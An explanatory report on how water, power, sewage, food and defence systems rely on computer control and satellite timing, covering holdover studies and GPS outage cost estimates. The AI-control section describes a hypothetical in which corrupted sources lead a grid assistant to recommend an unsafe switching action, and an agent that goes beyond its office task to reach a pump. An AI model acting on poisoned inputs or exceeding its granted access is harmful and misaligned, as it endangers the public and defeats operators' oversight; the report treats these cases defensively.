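# Critical infrastructure's dependence on satellites and computer control, and the risks of handing control to AI

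## How computers and satellites run essential services

Critical infrastructure is the equipment behind services that a society cannot go without for long, such as electricity, drinking water, sewage and waste disposal, food supply and defence. Computers control most of its minute-to-minute operation. They read sensors, use a fixed program to calculate what to change, and move valves, switches and motors. Many use satellites for timing, positioning or communications. Engineers call this combination of sensors, computers and moving equipment a control system, or operational technology (OT), to distinguish it from office information technology.

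Infrastructure owners are adding artificial intelligence to these systems to forecast, advise and sometimes act, and attackers can use it to break in. How much harm could follow depends on which computers can command which machines, what stops a bad command, and whether anyone can still run the machines by hand.

### One pump

Suppose a pump lifts water from a well into a storage tank ten metres deep. Something has to measure the level. The Washington State Department of Health, in guidance on pump controls, lists electrodes, float switches and pressure sensors for the job. A pressure sensor sends its measurement onward as an electric current, and the University of Kentucky's *Control Equipment*, a description of typical pump-station hardware, gives the convention: between 4 and 20 milliamps, in proportion to the pressure. In this tank 4 milliamps would mean empty and 20 full, so

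level in metres = 10 × (current − 4) ÷ 16

and a reading of 12 milliamps means five metres of water. The scale starts at 4 because a cut wire carries no current at all. A reading of zero therefore points to a fault and not to an empty tank.

The current goes to a controller, a small industrial computer that is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC) or a similar device called a remote terminal unit. The controller repeatedly reads the sensor, applies its program and sets its outputs. The program here could simply start the pump when the water falls below three metres, stop it when the water rises above eight, and otherwise leave it as it is. The gap between the two levels keeps the motor from switching on and off every few seconds. While the pump runs, the water rises and the sensor's reading changes. The controller switches the motor through separate equipment that supplies its power.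 In the University of Kentucky's typical station, 110-volt control circuits operate the switchgear that feeds 480 volts to the pump.

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same loop in general terms. A sensor measures, a controller compares the measurement with a target value called the set point, and an actuator such as a motor, valve or circuit breaker changes the process. Such loops repeat at intervals of milliseconds to minutes.

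Engineers call this a closed loop because each result feeds into the next decision. An open loop follows fixed settings regardless of the result. Some water systems use open loops to fill their tanks at set times, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's fact sheet *Responsible Use of Positioning, Navigation, and Timing Services* (2023). The clock may well get its time from a satellite, and if it is wrong, a tank can overfill. If a level sensor controlled the filling, the same error would mostly put wrong times in the log.

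Manual operation bypasses the computer. The University of Kentucky's station has a local panel with start and stop buttons and a remote/local switch. When the switch is set to remote, the remote unit runs the pump and the buttons do nothing. Switching to local enables the buttons and locks out the remote unit.

### From the pump to the office

A water company may have hundreds of such sites and cannot post someone at each. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system connects them to one control room by radio, telephone line, cable or satellite. In an example from NIST, a central server polls the field equipment at a fixed interval, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends new set points (target values) when needed. Operators therefore seldom move a machine directly. They change a set point, and the controller on site adjusts the machine to meet it.

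The University of Kentucky describes how a number entered by an operator controls a valve that regulates water pressure. The valve can be set from 30 to 300 pounds per square inch (psi), and its motor takes 270 seconds to cover that range, so the setting changes by 1 psi per second. When an operator enters an increase of 5 psi, the remote unit runs the motor for five seconds. If the unit or the communications link then fails, the valve stays where it is.

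Local control can thus continue when the link to the control room is lost. A pump keeps filling its tank using the program it already has, but operators can no longer monitor the tank or intervene. False readings are a separate danger because, as NIST points out, they can disguise an unauthorised change or lead operators to take a harmful step.

Some processes are too dangerous to leave to one computer, so chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites typically add a separate safety system. Its own sensors, logic and actuators force the process into a safe state when a measurement passes a preset limit, whatever the control system commands. Designers traditionally gave the safety system no connection to anything else. NIST reports that some modern safety systems exchange data with the control system, and a vendor may even put both into one device. This gives operators more information but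 reduces the separation between the two systems. A float switch near the rim of the tank can give a pump station similar protection. Rising water lifts the float, which cuts the motor's power without any software.

The company's office network, which handles email, billing and planning, sits above all this. The whole arrangement is usually mapped using the Purdue model. According to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, the model was developed at Purdue University in the early 1990s to define how control systems and business networks should relate. In their *Principles for the Secure Integration of AI in OT*, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, give examples of established and potential uses of AI at each of the model's six levels.

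| Level | What it holds | In the pump example | Examples of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Level sensor, pump motor | None on the device; its data can train models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | The computer that starts and stops the pump | Small trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA and operators' screens | The screen that shows the tank level | Models that pick up early signs of a fault and alert operators |
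| 3: site-wide supervisory | Archives of readings, production software | The history of every pump | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office computers | Billing, planning, email | Language models and AI agents for business tasks, analysis of plant data |

NIST recommends that firewalls permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at level 4 cannot connect directly to a controller at level 1. It also suggests a buffer zone between segments. A one-way gateway that only lets data out of the plant is stricter, because no command can come back through it.

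The Purdue model describes an ideal network. Control systems once ran in isolation on specialised hardware, but owners have since connected them to business networks, opened them to remote access and moved them onto ordinary operating systems, which leaves them much more exposed to the outside world. The equipment also stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers, and NIST warns that many older devices have no encryption or password protection. An intruder who reaches one of these devices may therefore face no further barriers.

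### What satellites supply

Satellites provide time, position, communications and observation.

Time and position come out of one calculation. Each satellite in a navigation system such as the American GPS or the European Galileo carries atomic clocks and broadcasts the time and its own location. A receiver works out how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get a distance. Its own clock is slightly wrong, however, and the same error enters every distance:

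measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × receiver's clock error)

That leaves four unknowns, the three coordinates and the clock error, and signals from four satellites are enough to solve for them. For much of infrastructure, the clock error is the most useful of the four, because a receiver that can correct its own clock can keep time to well under a millionth of a second without an atomic clock.

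Equipment that needs steady time rarely uses the satellite signal directly. *GPS Critical Infrastructure* (Caverly, 2011) describes the normal arrangement, in which the receiver keeps correcting a local oscillator that continues alone if the signal disappears. Engineers call the period in which the oscillator stays accurate enough "holdover", and its length depends on the oscillator's quality and the accuracy the service needs. Loss of signal is a practical concern because the signals are weak by the time they reach the ground. Jamming overwhelms them with noise, while spoofing replaces them with false ones that the receiver accepts, so a spoofed clock goes wrong without any gap in the signal to reveal the fault. EPA lists radio time broadcasts, internet time servers and good internal clocks as alternatives.

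In 2011 Caverly counted 15 of the 18 infrastructure sectors then on the US list as users of GPS timing, and rated it essential in 11. The list now has 16 sectors, and CISA's *Space Systems and Services* describes all of them as reliant on position, navigation and timing from space. The UK government says the country gets these services almost entirely from satellites, mainly GPS. The degree of reliance varies widely. A mobile phone network needs precise time to keep its transmitters synchronized, while a water company without satellite signals may lose little more than a quick way to find a buried valve. Because so many services depend on the same source, one fault can affect many of them at once. The UK National Risk Register's *Loss of Positioning, Navigation and Timing (PNT) services* describes a worst-case scenario, used for planning, in which a constellation sends out corrupt data and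 then has to shut down, disrupting transport, communications, finance and energy.

Communications satellites reach places that cables do not. In Australia, the Sky Muster service brings internet access to remote areas beyond the rest of the national broadband network, according to the Critical Infrastructure Security Centre's *Space Technology Dependencies*. Control systems also use satellite links to carry readings and commands, which leaves them exposed if the links fail. Hague's *Tackling Cyberthreats to and from Outer Space* reports that a cyber-attack on the European KA-SAT service in February 2022 cut off satellite monitoring and remote control of 5,800 German wind turbines.

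Observation satellites watch the weather, crops, water levels and missile launches. Via Satellite's *It's Unanimous* lists crop management as one use, and *EU Space for critical infrastructure protection*, from the European Union's space programme agency (EUSPA), describes how long records from the Copernicus satellites help to model changes in temperature and water level. Most of this data goes to people and forecasting models and seldom straight to a controller, so losing it for an hour would have little effect on equipment such as pumps. Missile warning is more urgent because a missile may arrive within the hour.

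### Sector by sector

Electricity allows the least delay because a grid stores very little energy, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. When consumption exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the frequency of the supply falls below its standard 50 or 60 cycles a second. Controllers on the generators respond to the frequency automatically, and control-room software then sends new output targets. People oversee dispatch, the slower process of choosing which power stations run and how hard. Protective relays act fastest, detecting a fault on a line and opening a breaker in a fraction of a second. NIST notes that most such devices can act on local programming without instructions from the control centre. Satellites provide a common clock, which lets instruments far apart compare the voltage wave at the same instant, and they also provide links to remote sites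 such as wind farms. Engineers and operators plan maintenance, authorise switching, handle emergencies and send out repair crews.

Engineers call a failure that causes further failures, in the same service or in others, a cascade. NIST gives a hypothetical example in which a microwave link fails and a grid's supervisory system can no longer monitor the grid. A large generator then goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance grows into a blackout that can stop water treatment and pipelines.

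Drinking water moves more slowly, and its operators vary widely in size. The United States has about 153,000 public drinking-water systems, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024), a report from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Around 80 percent of the systems that serve resident communities are small and together supply about 8 percent of the population; fewer than 1 percent supply more than 100,000 people each. Many operators use supervisory systems to monitor tank levels, switch pumps, adjust pressure and add chemicals. Chemical dosing uses a control loop much like the pump's. An instrument measures the chlorine in the water, and a controller speeds up or slows down the dosing pump. A dosing error can reach the tap, whereas a pumping error would more likely show up as low pressure or a flooded yard.

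Water companies use satellites to set the time on their supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems and to locate valves and vehicles. Some also run wells and wash filters at set times, according to EPA. People take samples, repair pipes and write the reports that regulators require, and West Virginia University says SCADA gives the operator of a small system more time for this work. This saving in labour becomes a problem in an emergency. EPA advises companies to practise manual operation, but acknowledges that most have too few staff to keep it up for long.

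A sewage lift station uses the same kind of control loop as a water tank, except that its pump starts when the pit is too full rather than when the tank is too empty. If the pump stops working, sewage keeps arriving until the pit overflows. At the treatment works, controllers also regulate the air that keeps the bacteria in the tanks alive. Most US sewage plants, like most drinking water systems, are small. According to GAO, 79 percent handle less than a million gallons a day, and those serve about a tenth of the population. Supervisory systems for sewage need accurate time for the same reasons as those for drinking water.

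Solid waste handling is harder to automate because the contents of each load vary. Sorting plants separate materials with screens, magnets and cameras that trigger jets of air, and people at the belt pull out what the machines miss. In an incinerator, automatic controllers regulate the feed of waste, the air supply and the temperature, while staff watch from a control room and deal with blockages. Satellites mainly help collection lorries navigate, and drivers can use paper maps if the signal fails.

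The food supply has no single control room. Farmers use GPS to steer tractors, map yields, guide soil sampling and work in poor visibility, according to King's College London. In a cold store, a thermometer controls a compressor in a simple loop, much as a level sensor controls a pump. Without electricity, the store can't be cooled any further and relies on the cold already in the building. Shops hold small stocks and use software to reorder goods based on the day's sales, so deliveries have to arrive just in time. According to the trade magazine Professional Security, the UK government argued when it published its first National Space Security Policy that distribution without satellites would be slower and would risk delays, shortages and bottlenecks. This is the government's reasoning, not a measurement. People still drive and load the lorries and decide what to grow, and they can place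 orders by telephone, though far fewer than software can.

Armed forces use satellites for nearly everything that involves distance. Chatham House's *Position, navigation and timing (PNT)* describes NATO's use of GPS for timing and navigation, and Space Symposium 365's *Space Is Critical Infrastructure; Securing It Is a National Imperative* lists command and control, missile guidance, early warning and intelligence among the services that US forces get from satellites. To warn of a missile attack, satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, computers estimate its path, officers judge whether the alarm is real, and a commander decides what to do. The UK National Risk Register's *Deliberate disruption of UK space systems and space-based services* calls secure global communications key to the country's ability to protect and defend itself. Military bases also buy electricity and water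 from civilian networks, so disruption to those networks affects the bases too.

### Four degrees of control

An AI system in any of these services can have more or less authority. CISA and ASD's ACSC distinguish passive systems, which make recommendations, from active systems, which directly influence control. A finer scale has four degrees, each of which the pump example can illustrate.

At the lowest degree of control, the AI only advises. It reads a copy of the pump's history, forecasts tomorrow's demand and suggests filling the tank before dawn, when electricity is cheap. An operator then types in a new set point or ignores the suggestion. The AI has no connection for sending commands to the pump.

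At the next level up, the AI prepares the change itself, such as starting the pump at four metres instead of three. Once an operator approves it by pressing a button, software writes the new number to the controller.

An AI that acts alone within fixed limits doesn't need anyone to press a button. It may set the water level at which the pump starts anywhere between two and five metres, at any hour. The controller rejects values outside that range, and the float switch still cuts the motor if the tank is about to overflow.

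At the highest degree the AI acts alone without such limits. It can choose any level, rewrite the controller's program or silence the alarms.

A limit is reliable only if the AI cannot change it. A range check inside the controller blocks out-of-range commands as long as the AI cannot reprogram the controller. An instruction to stay between two and five metres works only if the AI follows it.

By this scale, the pump's ordinary controller already acts alone within fixed limits. So does a protective relay, which cannot wait for anyone's approval. NIST explains that some processes have timing requirements that people cannot reliably meet. AI changes the kind of program in control. An engineer can read the pump controller's short set of rules and predict what it will do at any water level, but cannot be as sure what a trained model will do. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that such a model can lose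 accuracy when conditions differ from its training data, and that its decisions can be hard to explain or correct.

Human approval can also be a weaker safeguard than it looks. In *SoK*, a survey of AI and infrastructure security, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical grid control room with an AI assistant that draws on manuals, incident tickets and suppliers' notices. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. An operator short of time approves it, so the attacker has chosen the action even though a person formally made the decision. The outcome depends on whether operators really check what they approve. Thapa and colleagues recommend what they call bounded deployment, which combines human approval with narrow permissions, isolation and a way to undo changes.

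In all four degrees of control, the owner grants the AI its authority. An AI can also reach the pump without permission. The intruder might be a person using AI tools or an AI agent, which is a system that takes actions through software over many steps. The intruder could enter the office network with a stolen password, find a connection meant for remote maintenance and reach the supervisory system. It would then have whatever powers the stolen account has, regardless of how much control the owner meant to give an AI. The distinction between granted and unauthorized control can be less clear when the owner installs an agent for a legitimate task on the office network and the agent goes beyond that task to reach the pump.

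An owner can test an AI before installing it, restrict its account and withdraw it, but against an intruder the owner has to rely on passwords, separation between the levels and early detection. The simplest safeguards work against both. The float switch cuts the motor whether the command came from an AI or an intruder, and an operator who can get to the station can switch the pump to local control and run it by hand.

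## Engineering studies of how long services last without satellite signals

When a clock loses its satellite signal, it goes into holdover and slowly drifts. Engineers estimate how long a service will last by comparing this drift with the timing error the service can tolerate. The estimates are unusually exact because engineers can measure drift in the lab and look up most tolerances in standards. However, the estimates cover only the clocks, and a service may keep working after its clocks exceed the tolerance or fail before they do.

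### One time in many places

Getting the time from satellites is easier for a receiver on a roof than for one in a car because the roof receiver doesn't move. *Considerations on the use of GNSS as a primary time reference* (2020), published by the ITU, the UN agency that sets telecommunications standards, describes how a fixed receiver averages its calculated position over a few thousand seconds and then treats that position as known. The receiver then has to calculate only its clock error, so in theory it needs one satellite instead of four.

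A GPS signal takes at least 65 milliseconds to reach the ground, and the receiver subtracts this delay. Lombardi (2021) reports in *An Evaluation of Dependencies of Critical Infrastructure Timing Systems*, a NIST technical note, that nearly all GPS-corrected clocks keep within a microsecond (a millionth of a second) of official time without any adjustment. Careful installation usually brings the error below a tenth of a microsecond.

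That accuracy matters when distant sites have to compare measurements or take turns. When lightning strikes a power line, for example, a pulse travels from the fault towards both ends at nearly the speed of light. Instruments at the two ends, A and B, record when it arrives, and the difference gives the location:

distance from A = ½ × (line length + pulse speed × (arrival time at A − arrival time at B))

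Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so clocks that disagree by one microsecond shift the estimated location of a fault by 150 metres. With towers 300 metres apart, that is about the largest error that would still direct a repair crew to the right one.

Many 4G and 5G mobile networks also need common time because their phones and base stations take turns transmitting on the same frequency. If the clocks of neighbouring stations are too far apart, one station transmits while the other is receiving signals from its phones. Cisco (2024) gives the limit as 3 microseconds between base stations, which operators meet by keeping each station within 1.5 microseconds of a common reference.

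Power grids use phasor measurement units to compare the voltage wave at distant substations. Each unit represents the wave as an arrow whose length is the size of the voltage and whose angle is the point reached in the cycle. The relevant standard allows a total error of 1 percent of the arrow's length. If the length is exactly right, that leaves an angle error of 0.01 radian, or 0.573 degrees. The wave moves through 2πf radians a second, where f is the grid's frequency, so

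allowed clock error = 0.01 ÷ (2πf)

The allowed error is equivalent to a clock error of 26.5 microseconds on a 60-hertz grid and 31.8 microseconds on a 50-hertz one. A clock that far off would leave no room for the instrument's other errors, so the standard recommends a time source at least ten times more accurate. Lombardi gives the desired accuracy as 1 microsecond.

### Working out the holdover

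The length of the holdover follows from a standard formula for clock error:

x(t) = x₀ + y₀·t + ½·D·t²

Here x₀ is the clock's error when the signal disappears, and x(t) is its error t seconds later. The term y₀ is the frequency error, and D is the rate at which it changes as the oscillator ages. A clock with a frequency error of 1 part in 10⁹ gains or loses a billionth of a second every second.

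The times in the table are for a clock that starts exactly right and does not age, so each is the tolerance divided by y₀. The mobile tolerances come from Calnex's *ITU-T G.8271 (General) One-Page Summary*, a guide to an ITU standard, and the others come from Lombardi.

| Function | Tolerance | Time to exceed it at 1 part in 10⁹ | Time to exceed it at 1 part in 10¹¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding line faults, strictest figure | 0.1 µs | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours |
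| Phasor measurement, desired accuracy | 1 µs | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 4G and 5G networks whose users take turns on one frequency | 1.5 µs | 25 minutes | 1.7 days |
| The same kind of 4G network, cells of 3 km or more | 5 µs | 83 minutes | 5.8 days |
| Phasor measurement, full 1% error at 60 Hz | 26.5 µs | 7.4 hours | 31 days |
| High-frequency share trading, EU | 100 µs | 28 hours | 116 days |
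| Grid disturbance recorders, North America | 2 ms | 23 days | 6 years |
| Automated share orders, US | 50 ms | 1.6 years | Over a century |

Clock ageing makes the longest of these times unrealistic. *Global Positioning System Timing Criticality Assessment*, a 2008 conference paper by Carroll and Montgomery based on a US government study, reports that the frequency of rubidium clocks, a fairly cheap type of atomic clock, drifts by 1 to 5 parts in 10¹⁰ a year as they age. If the frequency error starts at 1 part in 10¹¹ and grows at that rate, the clock's time error exceeds 26.5 microseconds after 15 to 23 days instead of 31. The time to reach the 1.5-microsecond limit falls only from 42 hours to 38 at the faster rate, because the error from ageing grows with the square of the time and is small in the first two days.

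Temperature changes y₀ within hours. If the air conditioning in an equipment room fails and the warmth raises a clock's frequency error from 1 part in 10¹¹ to 1 part in 10¹⁰, the clock drifts by 8.6 microseconds a day instead of 0.86. The formula cannot predict this change from the clock's earlier behaviour, and a power cut could easily shut down both the cooling and the satellite receiver.

Measured clocks also drift unevenly. Lombardi reports that a rubidium clock stayed accurate to within 1 microsecond for about 73 hours with its antenna disconnected, but was off by 5 microseconds after about 110 hours. Its average drift rate over the last 37 hours was roughly eight times that over the first 73. A caesium clock, which is a larger and costlier type of atomic clock, was still accurate to within 0.3 microseconds after eight months.

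Both of those clocks were in good working order. Carroll and Montgomery report that in jamming tests at White Sands Missile Range in November 2007, GPS-corrected quartz and rubidium clocks would all have drifted outside the top telecommunications grade in less than an hour. This does not contradict the 73-hour figure, because the grade limits frequency error, to 1 part in 10¹¹. A clock at exactly that limit loses only 0.036 microseconds in an hour, so a clock can fail the grade and still keep usable time for much longer.

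### The US timing study

The best-known attempt to apply this reasoning to a whole country is the 2011 US study that rated GPS timing essential in 11 of the 15 sectors using it. Caverly, of the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Infrastructure Protection, presented it on 27 April that year. For each of the 11 sectors, the study listed the required accuracy and the least robust type of oscillator in use. It then compared that oscillator's holdover, which is how long it stays accurate enough without GPS, with three outages: eight hours of accidental interference, 16 hours of space weather and several days of deliberate jamming.

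Communications, emergency services and transport had at least 24 hours of holdover, the time their clocks stay accurate enough without satellite signals, so only the jamming lasted longer. All three outages outlasted the holdover in the other eight sectors, which ranged from under 15 minutes for some banking clocks to 1.7 hours in manufacturing. Electricity had one hour.

The study is better evidence of where clocks are weak than of when services fail. Its one-hour figure is how long the weakest clocks keep the microsecond accuracy needed for phasor measurement and fault location, not how long the power stays on. Less than three years earlier, Carroll and Montgomery had written that power companies could generally tolerate GPS outages for several hours or days before problems developed.

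An older American mobile standard, CDMA, allowed a base station's clock to be off by up to 10 microseconds after eight hours without GPS. A clock that only just met that rule and drifted steadily would exceed today's 1.5-microsecond limit after 72 minutes.

### Services that stop and services that get worse

Mobile networks depend most on satellite time. Lombardi concludes that they could not continue to operate without GPS, and estimates that the United States had between 350,000 and a million GPS-corrected clocks at its mobile sites. Service would probably fail gradually. Carroll and Montgomery describe it degrading as base stations fall out of sync with each other, at a rate that depends on their backup clocks. GSM, an older mobile standard, would last longer because its stations need the right frequency but not the same time, and a rubidium clock can supply that frequency without outside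 correction.

Traditional digital telephone links tolerate even more. Lombardi calculates that two networks whose clocks err in opposite directions by 1 part in 10¹¹ take about 72 days to drift 125 microseconds apart. That drift loses one frame of data, which callers hear as noise or a dropped call.

Lombardi expects the grid to keep running without GPS much as it did before GPS existed, with more labour and poorer diagnosis than now. Operators would lose phasor comparisons and accurate fault location, and would struggle to reconstruct a blackout from recorders whose clocks differed. This expectation holds only while phasor data is used mainly to inform people. According to Lombardi, doubts about GPS reliability had dissuaded grid operators from pursuing fully automated operation. If they automated control using phasor data, a timing fault could directly cause equipment to operate.

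Stock exchanges would probably keep trading, because their timing tolerances are legal rules that let auditors prove which order came first. Investors would lose some protection against fraud, perhaps without anyone noticing. A 2019 cost estimate that Lombardi cites fits this ranking, with by far the largest timing losses in telecommunications and no substantial loss in finance.

Lombardi points out that engineers often based tolerances on the accuracy GPS could readily supply, so exceeding a tolerance does not always make a service physically fail.

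### Why a false signal can be worse than none

Jamming is usually detectable because the receiver loses the signal. The clock then goes into holdover and, on well-designed equipment, an alarm alerts the operator. The holdover formula applies from the start of holdover.

Spoofing may not trigger an alarm. Carroll and Montgomery explain that the clock may follow the false data for as long as the spoofing lasts, unless it has another source of time to check against. Even a very good oscillator gives no protection by itself, because the receiver adjusts it to match the false time.

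A patient attacker could also hide the change by shifting the clock slowly. At a billionth of a second each second, the false signal would use up the grid's 26.5-microsecond tolerance in 7.4 hours, and the drift would look like that of an ordinary free-running oscillator. Phasor units at that substation would then report false angles while units elsewhere reported true ones, and an operator could respond to a disturbance that did not exist.

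Jamming is easier than spoofing, which requires a signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. Carroll and Montgomery report that a US Air Force test squadron warned that jammers are simple to build or even buy. Holdover is enough against a short spell of jamming, but detecting spoofing requires an independent clock or signal and equipment to compare it with the satellite signal.

### What could take over

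Better clocks are the most direct backup. In 2008, Carroll and Montgomery put the price of a rubidium clock at $1,500 to $15,000 and that of a caesium clock at more than $30,000, which makes caesium too expensive for hundreds of thousands of mobile sites. Operators can instead install excellent clocks at a few central sites and distribute the time from there. An ITU standard requires such central clocks to stay accurate to better than 0.1 microseconds for up to 40 days after satellite signals disappear. That implies an average frequency error below about 3 parts in 10¹⁴.

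A companion standard links these clocks so that they can support one another through a regional outage. Cosart (2025), in *Latest Advancements in the ePRTC and cnPRTC*, dates the current version of the first standard and the original version of its companion to March 2024. ITU's *G.8272.2 Amd.2* (2026) records consent on 10 July 2026 to a second amendment, which edits one clause of the companion. The publication of these standards does not show how many operators have bought the equipment.

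Fibre can carry time from those central clocks, or from a national laboratory, without a radio signal that could be jammed. Lombardi cites demonstrations with errors near or below a ten-thousandth of a microsecond over up to hundreds of kilometres, and NIST began offering time over fibre in 2019. Use on the power grid lagged behind these demonstrations. GPS World's *DOE’s CAST best practices guide published* (2023) quotes a timing specialist who wanted the US Department of Energy and the power industry to build a complete network to show that the department's new guidance was affordable and workable.

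Radio signals from ground stations are stronger than those from satellites. The best-known candidate for a ground-based backup is eLoran, an upgrade of the wartime Loran navigation system that broadcasts at low frequency and high power. An eLoran receiver kept the top telecommunications grade throughout the White Sands jamming tests. The United States switched off its Loran stations in 2010, and in November 2021 NIST was still only suggesting that the country consider reviving the service. NIST's existing time stations cannot replace it because their signals can arrive as much as 15 milliseconds late.

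NIST also suggested a commercial service that sends time through the Iridium communications satellites. These satellites orbit at 781 kilometres, and their signals are at least 300 times stronger at the ground than GPS signals. Lombardi compared the publicly available American alternatives and found that only this service was both independent of GPS and accurate to a microsecond.

Receivers that use several satellite constellations are already on sale. They protect against a fault in one constellation, such as the GPS timing error of 2016, but help less against jamming. GPS and Galileo both broadcast on 1,575.42 megahertz, and the signals from all the constellations are similarly weak at the ground, so one jammer may block several at once.

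### What tolerance studies miss

A study can calculate holdover only for clocks that someone has listed. Carroll and Montgomery found users who did not know that their time came from GPS, often because it reached them through another company's server. In January 2020 Lombardi searched a public directory of internet time servers by source. Of the 191 active servers, 185 took their time from GPS and the other six from CDMA mobile signals, which relay GPS time. A company that chose any of these as its backup would still have depended on GPS. NIST's own internet servers are independent of GPS, but are accurate only to about 0.5 to 10 milliseconds.

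Dependence on satellite signals can also spread inside a building. Lombardi describes a hypothetical but not uncommon arrangement in which one rooftop antenna feeds one clock, which sets ten servers, each of which sets 1,000 computers. The owners of those computers may not know that they depend on the antenna.

In January 2007, a Navy exercise accidentally jammed GPS around San Diego harbour for about two hours. Carroll and Montgomery write that reports of failures began within 30 minutes and that the naval hospital's paging system shut down. A national table of sectors and oscillators would not have identified that paging system as vulnerable.

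The National Space Based PNT Advisory Board's *Protect, Toughen, and Augment GPS for Users* (2018) reported that users were still typically unaware of the weaknesses of GPS, and that those who knew of them were unwilling to pay for better equipment. Radionavigation Lab's *GNSS* (2025) quotes Caitlin Durkovich, a former US national security official, making much the same point.

Existing backups may not perform as specified. Some GPS-corrected clocks have no holdover software and run free as soon as the signal is lost, and a clock that was badly adjusted beforehand starts its holdover with a larger initial frequency error (y₀). An owner can test a clock by unplugging its antenna and measuring the drift against an independent reference. To learn whether the service survives, the owner has to leave the antenna unplugged until the clock drifts past its tolerance, which few would want to try on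 equipment that customers are using.

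## Models of what a long outage would cost and how it would spread

Economists estimate the cost of losing satellite navigation by asking users what they would do without it and putting a price on the answers, because nobody can switch it off across a whole country to see which services fail. The best-known national estimates are about $1 billion a day for the United States and £1 billion a day for the United Kingdom. Because the American economy is many times larger, the British estimate is about ten times higher as a share of national output.

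### A month without GPS in the United States

NIST commissioned the American study, *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019), from RTI International, a research institute. The study covered ten industries and drew on nearly 200 experts and on surveys of land surveyors and smartphone users. It mainly estimated what GPS had contributed since the 1980s, compared with a world in which older systems such as Loran had continued, and put the total at roughly $1.4 trillion by 2017.

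A sudden outage needs a separate estimate, because the United States has since switched Loran off and users could not fall back on it. O'Connor and colleagues assumed that GPS fails without warning for 30 days, that Galileo and the other constellations fail too, and that users have only the backups they already own. The Department of Commerce chose the 30-day length, and the economists thought an outage that long was unlikely.

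Losing GPS for a month would cost $30.3 billion, or about $1 billion a day, with a range of $16 billion to $35 billion for the total. The maritime industries would lose $10.4 billion, more than any other sector outside farming, even though GPS had brought mariners almost no benefit over the alternatives they once had. Telecommunications would lose $9.8 billion, with a range of $5.5 billion to $14.2 billion. If the outage fell in the planting season of April and May, farmers who steer and sow by GPS would lose another $15.1 billion, raising the daily cost to $1.5 billion.

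To estimate what an outage would cost vehicle fleets, O'Connor and colleagues started with one month of the savings that GPS tracking and dispatch brought fleet owners in 2017, about $4.2 billion. They reduced this to $4.14 billion by assuming that drivers who had learned to leave engines idling less would keep the habit. They added nothing for businesses that could not operate at all. They also added nothing for dispatchers losing contact with their drivers, although they expected mobile service to degrade badly in the same outage. The study therefore estimates each industry's losses largely as if the others were still working. O'Connor and colleagues recommend treating the total as a rough order of magnitude, and probably an underestimate.

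### A week without it in the United Kingdom

London Economics' *Economic impact to the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (2017) estimates that a shorter outage of five days would cost £5.2 billion, based on published data and more than 35 expert consultations. Only £1.7 billion of this is lost output. The other £3.5 billion is what economists call lost utility, which includes damage and the loss of things people value but don't buy, such as time and faster medical help.

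Road users bear the largest share, £1.9 billion, because drivers without navigation take wrong turns and stop to read maps, which also delays commuters who know the way. Emergency services account for £1.5 billion, because call handlers would take longer to locate callers and ambulances would get stuck in the same traffic. Ports account for most of a further £1.1 billion in losses, because container cranes that position themselves by satellite stop working.

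London Economics estimated no loss in telecommunications and finance because the people it interviewed said their clocks would stay accurate enough for five days without satellite signals. This is less certain for mobile networks, because the rubidium clock that Lombardi measured drifted too far within five days for networks whose phones and base stations take turns transmitting.

*The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (Flytkjær and Sabri, 2023), an update written in 2021, lengthened the outage to seven days and put the cost at £7.6 billion. Most of the increase comes from the two extra days, which add £2.1 billion. Wider use of satellite navigation adds £1.2 billion, but better backups since 2017 remove almost exactly the same amount. Smartphones are one such backup because, unlike built-in satnavs, they can estimate their position from Wi-Fi and mobile masts. The estimated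 loss from road navigation fell by 16 percent despite the longer outage.

Flytkjær and Sabri also estimated that a one-day outage would cost £1.4 billion. That is more than the average daily cost of their week-long outage, so in their model the costs do not start low and rise as the outage continues.

They consider smaller disruptions more likely than a national one. In their example, 24 hours of jamming around the port of Dover leaves more than 850 lorries in a queue over 10 kilometres long and strands almost 4,000 passengers. They put the possible loss at up to £334 million, the value of all the goods that pass through the port on an average day. This is an upper limit, since most delayed goods still arrive.

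### Why the two countries' figures differ

The shares of GDP below are approximate. Those for the 2017 UK study are based on London Economics' statement that £206 billion was 11.3 percent of GDP, which implies an annual GDP of £1.82 trillion, or £5 billion a day. Those in the other columns are based on assumed annual GDPs of $19.5 trillion and £2.2 trillion.

| | O’Connor and colleagues, US | London Economics, UK | Flytkjær and Sabri, UK |
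|---|---|---|---|
| Length of outage | 30 days | 5 days | 7 days |
| Total loss | $30.3bn ($45.4bn in planting season) | £5.2bn | £7.6bn |
| Loss per day | $1.0bn ($1.5bn) | £1.03bn | £1.09bn |
| Share of daily GDP | 1.9% (2.8%) | 21% | 18% |
| Emergency services | No separate estimate | £1.5bn | £3.5bn |
| Roads | $4.1bn, vehicle fleets | £1.9bn, all drivers | £1.7bn, all drivers |
| Shipping and ports | $10.4bn | £1.1bn | £1.5bn |
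| Telecommunications | $9.8bn | None | None for fixed and mobile networks |
| Electricity | $0.3bn | No reliable estimate | No estimate |

With the higher GDP recorded for 2017, the first UK share would be closer to 18 percent than 21. Both percentages overstate the damage to output, because GDP does not include most of the utility that London Economics counted. Lost output alone comes to £344 million a day, or 7 percent of daily GDP. The American total also includes some value outside GDP, such as what people would pay for location services on their phones, but it has no separate entry for emergency services and no estimate of delays for all drivers.

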